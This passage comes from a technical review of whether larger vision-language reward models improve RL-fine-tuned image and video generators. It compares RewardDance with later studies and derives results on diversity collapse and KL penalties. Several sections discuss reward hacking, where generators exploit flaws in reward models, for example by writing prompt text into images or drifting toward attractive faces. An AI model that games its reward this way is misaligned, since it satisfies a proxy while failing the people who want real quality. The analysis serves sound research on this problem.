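The overall trend is much better supported than the individual steps. The gaps between the smallest and largest reward models, 21 points for text-to-video and 18 for image-to-video, are larger than the widest interval. In both video series and both Seedream image series, the five results rise with every increase in size. If size made no difference, a given series would do this only once in 120 times. The series share generators and probably reward models, so they are not independent evidence. They also cannot show how much results would vary between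 training runs at the same size.

### Does accuracy predict the result?

Wu and colleagues measured how often each reward model agreed with human choices on two sets of image pairs. The familiar set has 2,500 pairs held back from the reward models' training data. The unfamiliar set has over 4,000 pairs from public collections, including the ImageReward dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy, familiar pairs | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs |
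|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs falls as the reward model grows from 2 to 4 billion parameters, while accuracy on unfamiliar pairs never falls. The paper concludes that accuracy on unfamiliar pairs better predicts how good a generator will be, because it measures how well the reward model generalises.

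This holds for Seedream but not for FLUX.1-dev. The order of the reward models by their FLUX.1-dev results is 1, 4, 2, 8 and 26 billion parameters, the same as their order by accuracy on familiar pairs. The next table gives correlations calculated from the published figures, with the parameter count added for comparison. A correlation of 1 would mean the points lie on a straight line.

| Predictor | FLUX.1-dev score | Seedream 3.0 score |
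|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar pairs | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Logarithm of parameter count | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Five reward models are too few for differences this small to be meaningful, so we cannot tell from the data which kind of accuracy is more useful. Parameter count predicted the outcome at least as well as either kind of accuracy. For example, accuracy on unfamiliar pairs did not change between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but Seedream's score rose by 2.1 points. Either the larger model helped in some way that the test pairs did not measure, or the rise was due to chance.

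The unfamiliar pairs may not be a hard test of generalisation. Four of the five reward models scored higher on them than on the familiar pairs, which suggests that many of the unfamiliar comparisons were easier. The unfamiliar pairs are also ordinary images from existing datasets, not images from late in a generator's training.

Work on language models also gives reason to distrust a single accuracy figure. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which evaluated over 100 reward models, found that the best reward model for RLHF depends on the training setup. A reward model with a high benchmark score could still give much worse results if it came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

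### What else changes with size?

The reward models are versions of InternVL, an open family of VLMs. RewardDance does not specify which release, but it cites the paper on version 2.5, *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In the models described there, a vision encoder turns the image into features, and a language model processes these together with the text.

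| InternVL 2.5 model | Vision encoder | Language model | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.3 billion | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 367 billion |
| 2 billion | 0.3 billion | InternLM 2.5, 1.8 billion | 453 billion |
| 4 billion | 0.3 billion | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 252 billion |
| 8 billion | 0.3 billion | InternLM 2.5, 7 billion | 142 billion |
| 26 billion | 5.5 billion | InternLM 2.5, 20 billion | 221 billion |

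The four smaller reward models have vision encoders of the same size. The largest model's vision encoder is about 18 times as big, while its language model is less than three times the size of the 8-billion-parameter model's. Going from 8 to 26 billion parameters therefore changes the reward model's visual ability at least as much as its reasoning ability. Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs also rises by 9 points in this step, after rising by less than 3 points from 1 to 8 billion.

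A better encoder could plausibly cause such a jump, because a larger language model cannot recover details that the image features leave out. Chen and colleagues also attribute much of their largest model's efficiency to its encoder. That model outperformed a rival of similar size with a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder, despite training on about a tenth as many tokens. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect, and neither does RewardDance.

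The language models also come from different families. The 1- and 4-billion versions use Qwen and the others use InternLM, which may explain the dip in accuracy on familiar pairs. Within each family, accuracy rises with size, from 64.7% to 65.4% for Qwen and from 69.4% to 74.9% and 78.4% for InternLM. The FLUX.1-dev scores also rise within each family. Seedream's scores rise across all five sizes regardless of family, with an especially large increase from the 2-billion InternLM model to the 4-billion Qwen model.

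The same problem arises if ByteDance used the previous release, InternVL 2. Chen and colleagues' list of its parts shows that the encoder again grows only at 26 billion parameters, and that the 1- and 4-billion models again use language models from outside the InternLM family. Which part is responsible matters for predicting what happens beyond 26 billion parameters, though it may not matter to a developer who wants a better reward model. Wu and colleagues expect further gains at 70 or 100 billion, but in the next larger InternVL 2.5 models the encoder stays at 5.5 billion and only the language model grows.

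### How much do the other design choices contribute?

RewardDance combines several changes to the reward model, and Wu and colleagues tested some of them at 8 billion parameters.

| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Regressive, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Generative, one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Generative, with reference | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| Generative, with reference and reasoning data | – | 83.6 |

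The paper argues that a separate scoring head prevents a VLM-based reward model from scaling well, and that using the "yes" probability solves this problem. That change alone raised the score by 0.8 points on FLUX.1-dev and 0.3 on Seedream, both well within what chance could produce. Adding a reference brought the total gains to 2.2 and 0.9 points. On Seedream, the 8-billion-parameter regressive model did better than the 4-billion-parameter generative model with a reference, which scored 79.5.

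These figures cover only one model size, so they do not test the claim about scaling. Regressive reward models might improve just as much between 1 and 26 billion parameters. To find out, the team would also have needed to train regressive models at several sizes on the same data and judge them by the same human ratings.

Reasoning data had the largest effect in the table, raising Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6. The main experiment also reports 81.6 for the 8-billion-parameter reward model, so it probably left the reasoning data out at that size. The paper does not say whether the 26-billion-parameter model used it. If it did, part of that model's 3.2-point gain over the 8-billion model came from the reasoning data. If it did not, adding reasoning data to the 8-billion model raised the score almost two thirds as much as tripling the model's size.

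The benefit of a larger reward model may also depend on the generator. The team repeated the experiment with Seedream 3.0 Lite, which has about a fifth as many parameters as the full version. Increasing the reward model from 8 to 26 billion parameters raised the Lite version's score by 1.8 points, from 65.5 to 67.3, compared with 3.2 points for the full version. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger generators need larger reward models to reach their potential. That may be right, since a small generator may be unable to produce the images that a better reward model would score highly. But the two gains differ by only 1.4 points on 240 prompts, and the paper gives figures for the Lite version at only these two reward-model sizes.

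### Better prompt-following and less hacking

All the human scores for images measure agreement with the prompt, and judging by its caption, the table of video results does too. The gains on images are probably real, because they appear both in the human scores and on GenEval, an automatic test whose object detector played no part in the training. On GenEval, FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.66 to 0.75 and Seedream from 0.69 to 0.79, with Seedream's counting score rising from 0.67 to 0.88. GenEval has its own errors, and its results do not compare reward models of different sizes.

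A larger reward model can improve prompt-following without reducing reward hacking. If a small reward model cannot count reliably, it does not consistently reward the generator for drawing the right number of objects. That generator will then score lower than one trained with a better reward model, even if it has not hacked the reward. The paper's sample images fit this explanation. In complicated scenes, generators trained with small reward models draw the wrong number of objects, while the one trained with the 26-billion-parameter model draws the right number. None of the image runs in the main experiment ended below its starting score, so the results show that larger reward models bring larger gains, but not that they prevent damage caused by smaller ones.

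Hacking may also damage qualities that these ratings leave out. In the HPS run by Hong and colleagues, the visible fault was oversaturated colour, which a check of the prompt's key elements would miss. ByteDance's own benchmarks can cover more of these qualities. For *Seedream 2.0*, experts also rated the Bench-240 images for correct structure and aesthetic quality, but RewardDance reports neither rating. The video benchmark is even better suited to detecting such damage. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes how experts judge motion quality, aesthetics, agreement with the prompt and, for image-to-video, faithfulness to the first frame. The motion rating covers extra limbs, unnatural bending and subjects that hardly move, which are faults that a generator might develop by exploiting its reward model.

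Agreement with the prompt can improve while other qualities decline. The Seedream 2.0 team saw the reverse during ordinary fine-tuning, when training on highly artistic images made the generator follow prompts less well. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) is a closer parallel. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a reward for matching the prompt, and three annotators compared the results with images from other generators. Reinforcement learning considerably improved agreement with the prompt but reduced image quality. The paper suggests that the annotators who supplied the reward's tuning data had mainly considered agreement with the prompt. The example instruction in RewardDance also focuses on this agreement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their work mainly concerns such basic abilities and leave motion and aesthetics to future research.

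The most important omission is a curve of true quality against proxy reward. The paper shows how the reward changes during training but gives human ratings at only one point in each run, so readers can't tell whether quality was still rising, had levelled off or had passed its peak. The published final scores, 74.9 with the 1-billion model and 84.8 with the 26-billion model, are consistent with either of two scenarios. If the run with the smaller model peaked at 77 halfway through and then fell, while the run with the larger model rose steadily, that would be strong evidence that size limits over-optimisation. If both runs rose steadily, the larger model would only have taught the generator more.

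*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) plots such curves for a different task. It used VLMs of 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters to reward an agent that carries out instructions in a simulated environment, where the simulator can check whether the agent has succeeded. The curves show true success on held-out tasks throughout training for different reward models, and the more accurate models led to better agents.

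RewardDance's direct argument about hacking rests on the spread of the reward during training, which stayed wider with larger reward models. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), one of the few published replies, objects that this approach adjusts the statistics of the reward and does not deal with the weaknesses of the reward model itself. The criticism is a little unfair, because a larger reward model with better training data may well have fewer weaknesses. But it identifies a real gap, since RewardDance does not test how easily small changes to an image can raise each model's score. The reply appears in a discussion of related work and does not repeat the experiment.

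An outside team could repeat at least part of the experiment, because FLUX.1-dev and the InternVL models are openly available, though it would probably have to collect its own preference data. Using a different family of VLMs would make the result easier to interpret. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists the vision encoders in several families. The newer InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL also change their encoder between sizes. Google's Gemma 3 uses the same frozen encoder at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, so a difference between reward models built on those three could not come from the encoder.

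## Do other comparisons of reward-model size agree?

Other comparisons agree only in part. In RewardDance, the largest reward model produced the best generator every time. Two later studies trained image generators with nearly the same reward as each other, but a different one from RewardDance's. One found that a larger VLM did better on most tests, while the other found no gain beyond 30 billion parameters. In a study of video generators, a larger judge helped, but changing how its scores were combined helped slightly more. Two further studies got better results from small reward models than from larger ones, although neither was designed to isolate the effect of size.

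### A reward for predicting the prompt

The two image studies use VLMs without any preference data or further training. The VLM receives the generated image and then the prompt, one token at a time. The reward is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to each token:

R = (1/T) · Σₜ log p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the image and c₁ to c_T are the tokens of the prompt. If the prompt asks for two cats and the image shows five, the VLM gives the word "two" a lower probability and the reward falls. Some words are easy to predict from the rest of the sentence, whatever the image shows. That part of the reward is the same for every image of a prompt, so it cancels out when training compares those images with each other.

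An error in one word lowers the reward less when the prompt is longer. If the probability of "two" drops from 0.6 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the reward falls by 0.18 for a 10-token prompt but by only 0.006 for a 300-token prompt.

A generator could also exploit the formula by writing the prompt into the picture, as an early generator did with the number of turtles. A VLM that reads well would then predict every token, and a larger VLM might reward such lettering more because it reads better. GenEval's detector would probably reject a picture that contained only words, but it could pass one with a caption below correctly drawn objects.

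### Z-Image with judges of 8 and 32 billion parameters

In *PromptEcho*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained the openly available generator Z-Image with this reward, using the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL with the same training data and settings. In their own test, DenseAlignBench, Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared images from the trained and untrained generators on 2,000 detailed captions, judging only how well the images matched the prompt. The first row of the table shows the trained generator's wins minus its losses on this test, in percentage points. The other rows are public benchmarks of prompt-following.

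| Test | Untrained | 8-billion judge | 32-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseAlignBench, net wins | – | +18.3 | +26.8 |
| GenEval | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| DPG-Bench | 86.90 | 87.15 | 87.92 |
| TIIF-Bench, short prompts | 84.91 | 89.08 | 88.50 |
| TIIF-Bench, long prompts | 83.16 | 87.69 | 88.94 |

The 32-billion-parameter judge did better on everything except the short prompts of TIIF-Bench. It led by 8.5 points on DenseAlignBench. The 95% interval for a difference between two such scores is about ±6 points, so the choice of prompts probably does not explain the lead. However, each judge trained only one generator, so the results do not show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

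The comparison also favours the larger judge in one respect, because that 32-billion-parameter VLM wrote the training captions. Liu and colleagues deliberately use the same VLM to write and score captions, since different VLMs describe images differently, but the smaller judge had to score captions in the larger model's style. DenseAlignBench comes from the same set of captions. The public benchmarks use other prompts, but both generators had still trained on the larger model's captions.

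How the reward was obtained from the VLM mattered more than the VLM's size. When the team asked the 32-billion-parameter model to rate each image instead, the trained generator did slightly worse than the untrained one, with a net win rate of −3.3 points. The ratings were so coarse that images for the same prompt often received identical scores. Switching from ratings to prompt probabilities raised the net win rate by 30 points, compared with 8.5 points for quadrupling the VLM's size.

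### BAGEL with nine judges

*Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the same reward, called SpectraReward, with a wider range of VLMs. Jie Wu and Yu Gao, listed first and second on the RewardDance paper, also worked on this one. The generator was BAGEL, a unified model with one branch for understanding images and another for generating them. Eight of the nine judges were external VLMs, and the ninth was BAGEL's own understanding branch.

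Two of the judges are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters in total but uses 3 billion per token. The table gives both counts, in billions.

| Judge | Total | Active | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained BAGEL) | – | – | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 4 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
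| Gemma 3 | 12 | 12 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 3, pretrained only | 12 | 12 | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8 | 8 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 14 | 14 | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 | 8 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30 | 3 | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 235 | 22 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL's own branch | about 7 | about 7 | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Within Qwen3-VL, all three scores rise slightly from 8 to 30 billion total parameters, then fall at 235 billion to below those of the 8-billion model. If the models are ordered by active parameters instead (3, 8 and 22 billion), the scores fall at every step, so neither count supports a simple rule that larger judges are better.

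The decline could be noise. The largest drop between the 30- and 235-billion-parameter judges is 1.5 points, and the paper gives only one result per judge. A change as small as leaving out the token that marks the end of the prompt changed the GenEval score by one point. It is safer to conclude that the largest judge brought no visible benefit than that it did harm.

The 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 judges share a vision encoder, so only their language models differ in size. The GenEval score rose by 3.9 points with the larger judge, but both TIIF scores fell. The larger language model seems to have helped with GenEval's short, object-based prompts but not with TIIF's more varied instructions.

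Model family mattered more than size. At 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL beat InternVL3.5 by 3.3 points on GenEval and 4.6 on short TIIF prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge's ability to describe images stops improving beyond a moderate size, and that the extra capacity of larger models goes into reasoning and following instructions. The Gemma 3 results give this some support, since the version without instruction training did better on two of the three scores and tied on the third.

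### Does the judge need to match the generator?

BAGEL's own understanding branch beat the best external judge by 1.2 points on GenEval, but trailed it by 0.1 and 0.5 on TIIF-Bench. This is roughly a draw, which is still notable because the external judge is four times its size. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a match between the reward and the generator. BAGEL's understanding and generation branches share a tokenizer, a vision encoder and pretraining data, so the understanding branch may be better at interpreting the generator's images.

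One of their own tests suggests a narrower explanation, that BAGEL's advantage comes mainly from the generator's image encoder. BAGEL's understanding branch can take features from this encoder and from another built for understanding. With both, it reached 89.5 on GenEval and 85.1 on short TIIF prompts. Without the generator's features, it reached 87.8 and 83.6, no better than the external Qwen3-VL model of similar size. Sharing an encoder with the generator could itself help, or the second encoder may simply give the judge more detail.

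The team also tried OmniGen2, another unified model, whose understanding branch is a 3-billion-parameter VLM. Training with this branch as the judge gave an average score of 84.9 over four benchmarks, compared with 83.7 with the external 30-billion-parameter judge and 79.7 without training. Most of the lead over the external judge came from long TIIF prompts, and the external judge gave slightly better results on two of the four benchmarks.

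A match between judge and generator is not required. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has no understanding branch, yet training it with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL raised its GenEval score from 79.8 to 85.7 and its short TIIF score from 74.0 to 84.4. Training OmniGen2 with BAGEL's branch, and BAGEL with OmniGen2's, would test whether a match helps. The explanation would hold if each branch worked best with its own generator. If BAGEL's branch worked best with both, it would simply be the better judge.

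Matching may also have a drawback. If the generator and its judge learned the same mistake from shared pretraining data, the judge would not penalise it. Scores on the outside benchmarks improved overall, so shared errors did not cancel the gains in these runs, but longer training would give the generator more opportunity to exploit them.

### Wan2.1 with judges of 7 and 72 billion parameters

Video rewards, such as VideoAlign, usually have several components. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) argues that when these are added with fixed weights, a generator can raise one component at the expense of another, and that a component that scores all the clips for a prompt almost equally adds mostly noise.

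Their method, TaRoS, recalculates the weights for each group of clips. For each component it measures how far the scores r₁ to r_G are spread, using an index that is 0 when all the clips score the same and 1 when only one clip scores above zero:

S(r) = (√G − Σ|rᵢ| / √(Σrᵢ²)) / (√G − 1)

For four clips with rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the index is 0.18. For 0.515, 0.545, 0.555 and 0.585 it is only 0.002, although GRPO would give both groups the same advantages. TaRoS then calculates a utility for component j,

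gⱼ = h(r̄ⱼ − τⱼ) + β[S(rⱼ) − S(rⱼ₊₁)]

where r̄ⱼ is the component's average score in the group, τⱼ a threshold, h a smooth function such as a sigmoid, and β a constant. The components have a fixed order that starts with visual quality, and nothing is subtracted for the last one. Each component's weight is exp(gⱼ) divided by the sum of this quantity over all components.

The first term gives more weight to a component with high scores, and the second to one that still separates the clips. Suppose visual quality averages 0.85 with almost no spread, while prompt agreement averages 0.55 with an index of 0.18. With thresholds of 0.75, β at 0.3 and an ordinary sigmoid, the weights are 49% and 51%, so the method changes them very little. A steeper function would change them more.

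Li and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the video generator Wan2.1 for 220 steps, with VideoAlign and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL as judges. They then evaluated the results with VBench, an automatic benchmark that combines many measurements into a quality score and a semantic score. The published totals weight the quality score four times as heavily as the semantic score.

| Training | Judge | Quality | Semantic | Total |
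|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.15 | 65.31 | 79.58 |
| Plain DanceGRPO | VideoAlign | 82.81 | 66.06 | 79.46 |
| Plain DanceGRPO | Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 82.83 | 66.22 | 79.72 |
| TaRoS | VideoAlign | 83.23 | 66.26 | 79.84 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 83.03 | 67.32 | 79.90 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 83.66 | 68.15 | 80.56 |

With plain DanceGRPO, even the 72-billion-parameter judge raised the total score by only 0.14 points. The semantic score rose, but the quality score fell. With adaptive weighting, the same judge improved both. Adaptive weighting added 0.84 points at 72 billion parameters, while moving from the 7- to the 72-billion-parameter judge under TaRoS added 0.66. These are small differences between single runs. The team did not train with plain DanceGRPO and the 7-billion-parameter judge, so the effect of size without adaptive weighting is unknown.

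Aesthetic quality can fall even with the largest judge. When the team trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 with TaRoS and the 72-billion-parameter judge, the VBench total rose from 81.46 to 82.09, but the aesthetic quality score fell from 65.33 to 60.68.

Li and colleagues claim that a larger judge delays reward saturation but cannot prevent it. Their reward curves show VideoAlign's scores levelling off and fluctuating late in training. This starts later with a larger judge, and later still with TaRoS. The curves support the claim about timing, but saturation is not the same as reward hacking. The scores for a prompt can become equal because all the clips are good, because each has a fault that the judge fails to detect, or because the clips have become alike.

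The argument for a larger judge also relies on a test with about 2,000 real videos, grouped by subject. The coefficient of variation of the groups' average scores (their standard deviation as a percentage of their mean) was 55.8% for VideoAlign and 3.4% for the 72-billion-parameter VLM. The team takes the lower figure as a sign of less bias towards particular subjects. But a judge that gave every video nearly the same score would also have a low figure, and it would be useless for training.

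### What preference training does to a VLM

The untrained VLMs in these studies keep whatever visual skills they learned in pretraining. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that preference training can damage those skills. They tested reward models on counting, positions and combinations of objects by showing one image with two descriptions and checking which scored higher. The image is the same for both, so its beauty cannot affect the answer. The table compares accuracy on these tests with accuracy at predicting human choices between images.

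| Reward model | Human choices | Visual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, untrained | 56.6% | 89.4% |
| HPSv3, 7 billion | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion, untrained | 55.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion, trained on preferences | 66.3% | 78.4% |
| The same, with added visual training | 66.3% | 85.3% |

Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL as the starting point of HPSv3, but Ma and colleagues describe HPSv3 as a fine-tuned version of the earlier Qwen2-VL. Part of the 12.9-point gap may therefore come from differences between the two releases. The 2-billion-parameter model is a cleaner test of preference training, which lowered its score by 7 points. Without preference training, the 7-billion-parameter VLM scored only 4 points higher than the 2-billion-parameter one, so preference training can reduce visual skill by more than a severalfold increase in parameters improves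 it.

More cautious fine-tuning, such as updating fewer layers, preserved little of the skill that was otherwise lost. Training the probability of "yes" instead of a new scoring head preserved much more, but the resulting model predicted human choices about 2 points less well. The better preservation of skill gives some support to RewardDance's argument for generative reward models.

The remedy in the last row of the table was to add training pairs with one image and two descriptions, which made up about a quarter of the data. The team then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several reward models. After 50 iterations, the generator trained with this 2-billion-parameter reward model scored 61.5% on GenEval, higher than those trained with the other reward models, including the 7-billion-parameter HPSv3. HPSv3 also has a different backbone and preference data, and Su and colleagues do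 not present this as a controlled comparison.

Some of their sample images appear to show reward hacking. When prompted for a flat vector logo on a white background, the generator trained with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on black. HPSv3 tended to push generators towards conventionally attractive faces whatever the prompt asked for, despite having more parameters and over a million preference pairs.

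Preference training can also help a small judge beat a larger one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*RationalRewards*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to critique each image before scoring it. A 32-billion-parameter version first wrote explanations for known human choices, and the smaller model then learned to produce such explanations without seeing the choice. The team used the smaller model as the reward for training three generators, and compared it with the 32-billion-parameter model without this training and with MultiReward, an existing reward that outputs only a number. The scores are from UniGenBench++, which measures prompt-following.

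| Generator | Untrained | MultiReward | Untrained VLM, 32 billion | RationalRewards, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 60.97 | 60.12 | 66.53 | 70.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.71 | 62.55 | 66.71 | 70.56 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.36 | 75.61 | 80.17 | 82.60 |

The smaller judge won with every generator, by 2.4 to 3.9 points. It had learned from both the larger judge and 80,000 human choices, so the result does not show that size is unimportant. The result again shows that accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness in training, since the two judges were practically equal, at 64.2% and 64.1%, on one test of human preferences between generated images. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in training to stability. A VLM without preference training may give clearly different scores to images of similar quality, which adds noise to the reward. Preference training makes the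 scores more consistent.

The untrained 32-billion-parameter VLM improved all three generators here, but ratings from the same VLM made Z-Image slightly worse in PromptEcho. The form of the ratings may explain the difference. RationalRewards scores several aspects of each image, using decimal places. If the untrained judge scored images in a similar way, it would have produced far fewer ties than PromptEcho's single coarse rating.

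### Why the results differ

None of these studies changed only the size of the reward model, and most of them measured only how good the final generator was.

| Study | Generator | Judge sizes, in billions | What varied besides size | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, PromptEcho | Z-Image | 8 and 32 | Captions written by the larger judge | Final quality |
| Huang and colleagues | BAGEL | 4 to 235 | Model family, active share of parameters, later training | Final quality |
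| Li and colleagues | Wan2.1 | 7 and 72 | Reward weighting, in the plain runs | Final quality, reward saturation |
| Su and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, SANA | 2 and 7 | Backbone, preference data, visual training | GenEval during training, sample images |
| Wang and colleagues, RationalRewards | FLUX.1-dev and two others | 8 and 32 | Preference training, written critiques | Final quality, hacking in sample images |

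Much of the disagreement with RewardDance may come from differences in the range of reward-model sizes tested. The later studies mostly start at 7 or 8 billion parameters, but two thirds of RewardDance's gain on Seedream between 1 and 26 billion came below that size. A small gain on BAGEL from 8 to 30 billion is consistent with this explanation. The 235-billion-parameter result is harder to reconcile with RewardDance's prediction of further gains at 70 or 100 billion, although that prediction was about VLMs trained on preferences.

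PromptEcho and SpectraReward are harder to reconcile, because they use almost the same formula and the same family of VLMs. In PromptEcho, quadrupling the judge's size to 32 billion parameters raised Z-Image's GenEval score by 5 points. In SpectraReward, moving from 8 to 30 billion raised BAGEL's by only 0.5. This may be because PromptEcho's larger judge uses all its parameters for each token, while SpectraReward's is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion. But training Z-Image with that model raised GenEval by 9 points from its starting score, compared with 7 for PromptEcho's larger judge. This comparison is rough, because the two papers used different training methods and prompts and measured different starting scores. The captions are a more likely reason, since PromptEcho's smaller judge had to score long descriptions written in the larger one's style.

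In most of the later studies, some other choice also mattered more than size. It was the method of getting a score from the VLM in PromptEcho, the model family in SpectraReward and, by a small margin, the weighting in TaRoS. In RewardDance, the exception, size affected Seedream's score much more than the design changes did. A developer who already has a judge of about 8 billion parameters may therefore gain more by improving how it scores images than by replacing it with a larger one.

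There is less evidence on reward hacking than on quality. The most direct example is in RationalRewards, where Qwen-Image's pictures get worse under rewards without critiques while the training reward keeps rising. MultiReward also left Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev below their starting scores on UniGenBench++. But that comparison is between kinds of reward model, not sizes. DiT-Reward tracked scores from outside judges throughout training, but didn't train a generator on its smaller reward model. None of these studies trained generators on two sizes of the same reward model and tracked an independent measure of quality past its peak, so they don't show whether a larger reward model is harder to exploit.

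## How does exploration change during training?

Researchers who fine-tune generators with reinforcement learning often worry that a generator will stop exploring. They use the word for three different things:

- sampler noise, the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each step during training;
- output variety, the differences among finished images for the same prompt; and
- discovery, which occurs when a generator starts making images that the original version almost never made, such as correct images for a prompt it used to fail.

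A generator's outputs can become less varied during training even as it learns to solve new prompts. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on GenEval with a KL penalty and a constant noise setting. By the end, output variety had fallen by a third, yet the generator could solve prompts that the original had failed in all 32 attempts.

### Why maximising a reward narrows the outputs

Suppose a generator could give any probability p(x) to each possible image x for a prompt. Its average reward would be the sum of p(x)·r(x) over all images, where r(x) is the reward for image x. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the average reward is highest when all the probability goes to the highest-scoring image. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* proves this as a lemma. If several images tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal,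 and so is always generating the same one. The lemma holds for every reward function and every training method that maximises only the average reward.

The lemma is about diversity collapse, although the paper presents it as proof that reward hacking is inevitable. The argument does not require any error in the reward, because even a reward that measured true quality perfectly would be highest for a generator that repeated the single best image. A larger reward model would only change which image the generator repeats. An earlier remedy failed for the same reason. Researchers had randomly disabled over 95% of the reward model during training, but the average over these random choices is itself a reward function with its own best image.

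Actual training does not reach this extreme because the network is limited and training ends. The lemma shows that training pushes towards less variety, but not how quickly variety falls.

A KL penalty changes the optimum. If the generator maximises the average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original distribution p₀, the best distribution is

p\*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute r(x) = β[ln p\*(x) − ln p₀(x) + ln Z] into the objective. It becomes

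β ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*)

Only the second term depends on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at p = p\*.

For example, suppose the original generator makes only three images for a prompt. It makes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 3.

| Objective | A | B | C | Average reward | Chance that two outputs differ |
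|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.50 | 54% |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 1.76 | 64% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 2.06 | 66% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 2.59 | 49% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 3.00 | under 0.1% |
| Reward only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 0% |

Variety rises at first because the best image starts out rare, then falls once that image dominates. If two images have equal rewards, the KL penalty keeps them in their original proportions. Without the penalty, the model could drop either one without losing reward.

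The formula also shows how a KL penalty limits discovery. An image that the original generator never makes has p₀ = 0, so its probability stays at zero. An image that is a million times rarer than a typical one but scores one point higher becomes equally common only when β falls to about 0.07. At that β, a one-point difference in score makes the lower-scoring image a million times rarer relative to the higher-scoring one. A penalty weak enough to make such rare images common therefore does little to preserve variety among images with different scores.

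The right penalty strength depends on the generator. The same paper trained two generators on PickScore with a gradient method. Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked best at a strength of 0.1 and broke down at much higher values, while the larger Stable Diffusion XL gave good images at 10. According to the formula, a strong penalty should leave a generator almost unchanged, so the breakdown must come from how training approximates or optimises the objective.

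### Why constant noise does not preserve variety

Researchers often measure a language model's exploration by its policy entropy, the average uncertainty in its choice of the next token. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so training can raise or lower this entropy, and developers can add a bonus for keeping it high. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu et al., 2026) explains why this measure does not work for flow-matching generators.

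During training, each sampling step has the form

xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ) + σₜ√Δt · ε

where the network determines the mean μ, and ε is Gaussian noise with d independent components, one for each number in the image representation. The log-probability of the result is

ln p = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ)‖² / (2σₜ²Δt) − (d/2) ln(2πσₜ²Δt)

Entropy is the average of −ln p. The difference between xₜ₋₁ and its mean is just the added noise, so the first term reduces to −‖ε‖²/2, which averages −d/2. The entropy of the step is therefore

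H = d/2 + (d/2) ln(2πσₜ²Δt)

The entropy of each step depends on the noise setting, the step size and the number of components, but not on the network's weights, so training cannot change it. The entropy of the whole path from noise to image is also constant, since it is the sum of the entropies of the starting noise and all the steps.

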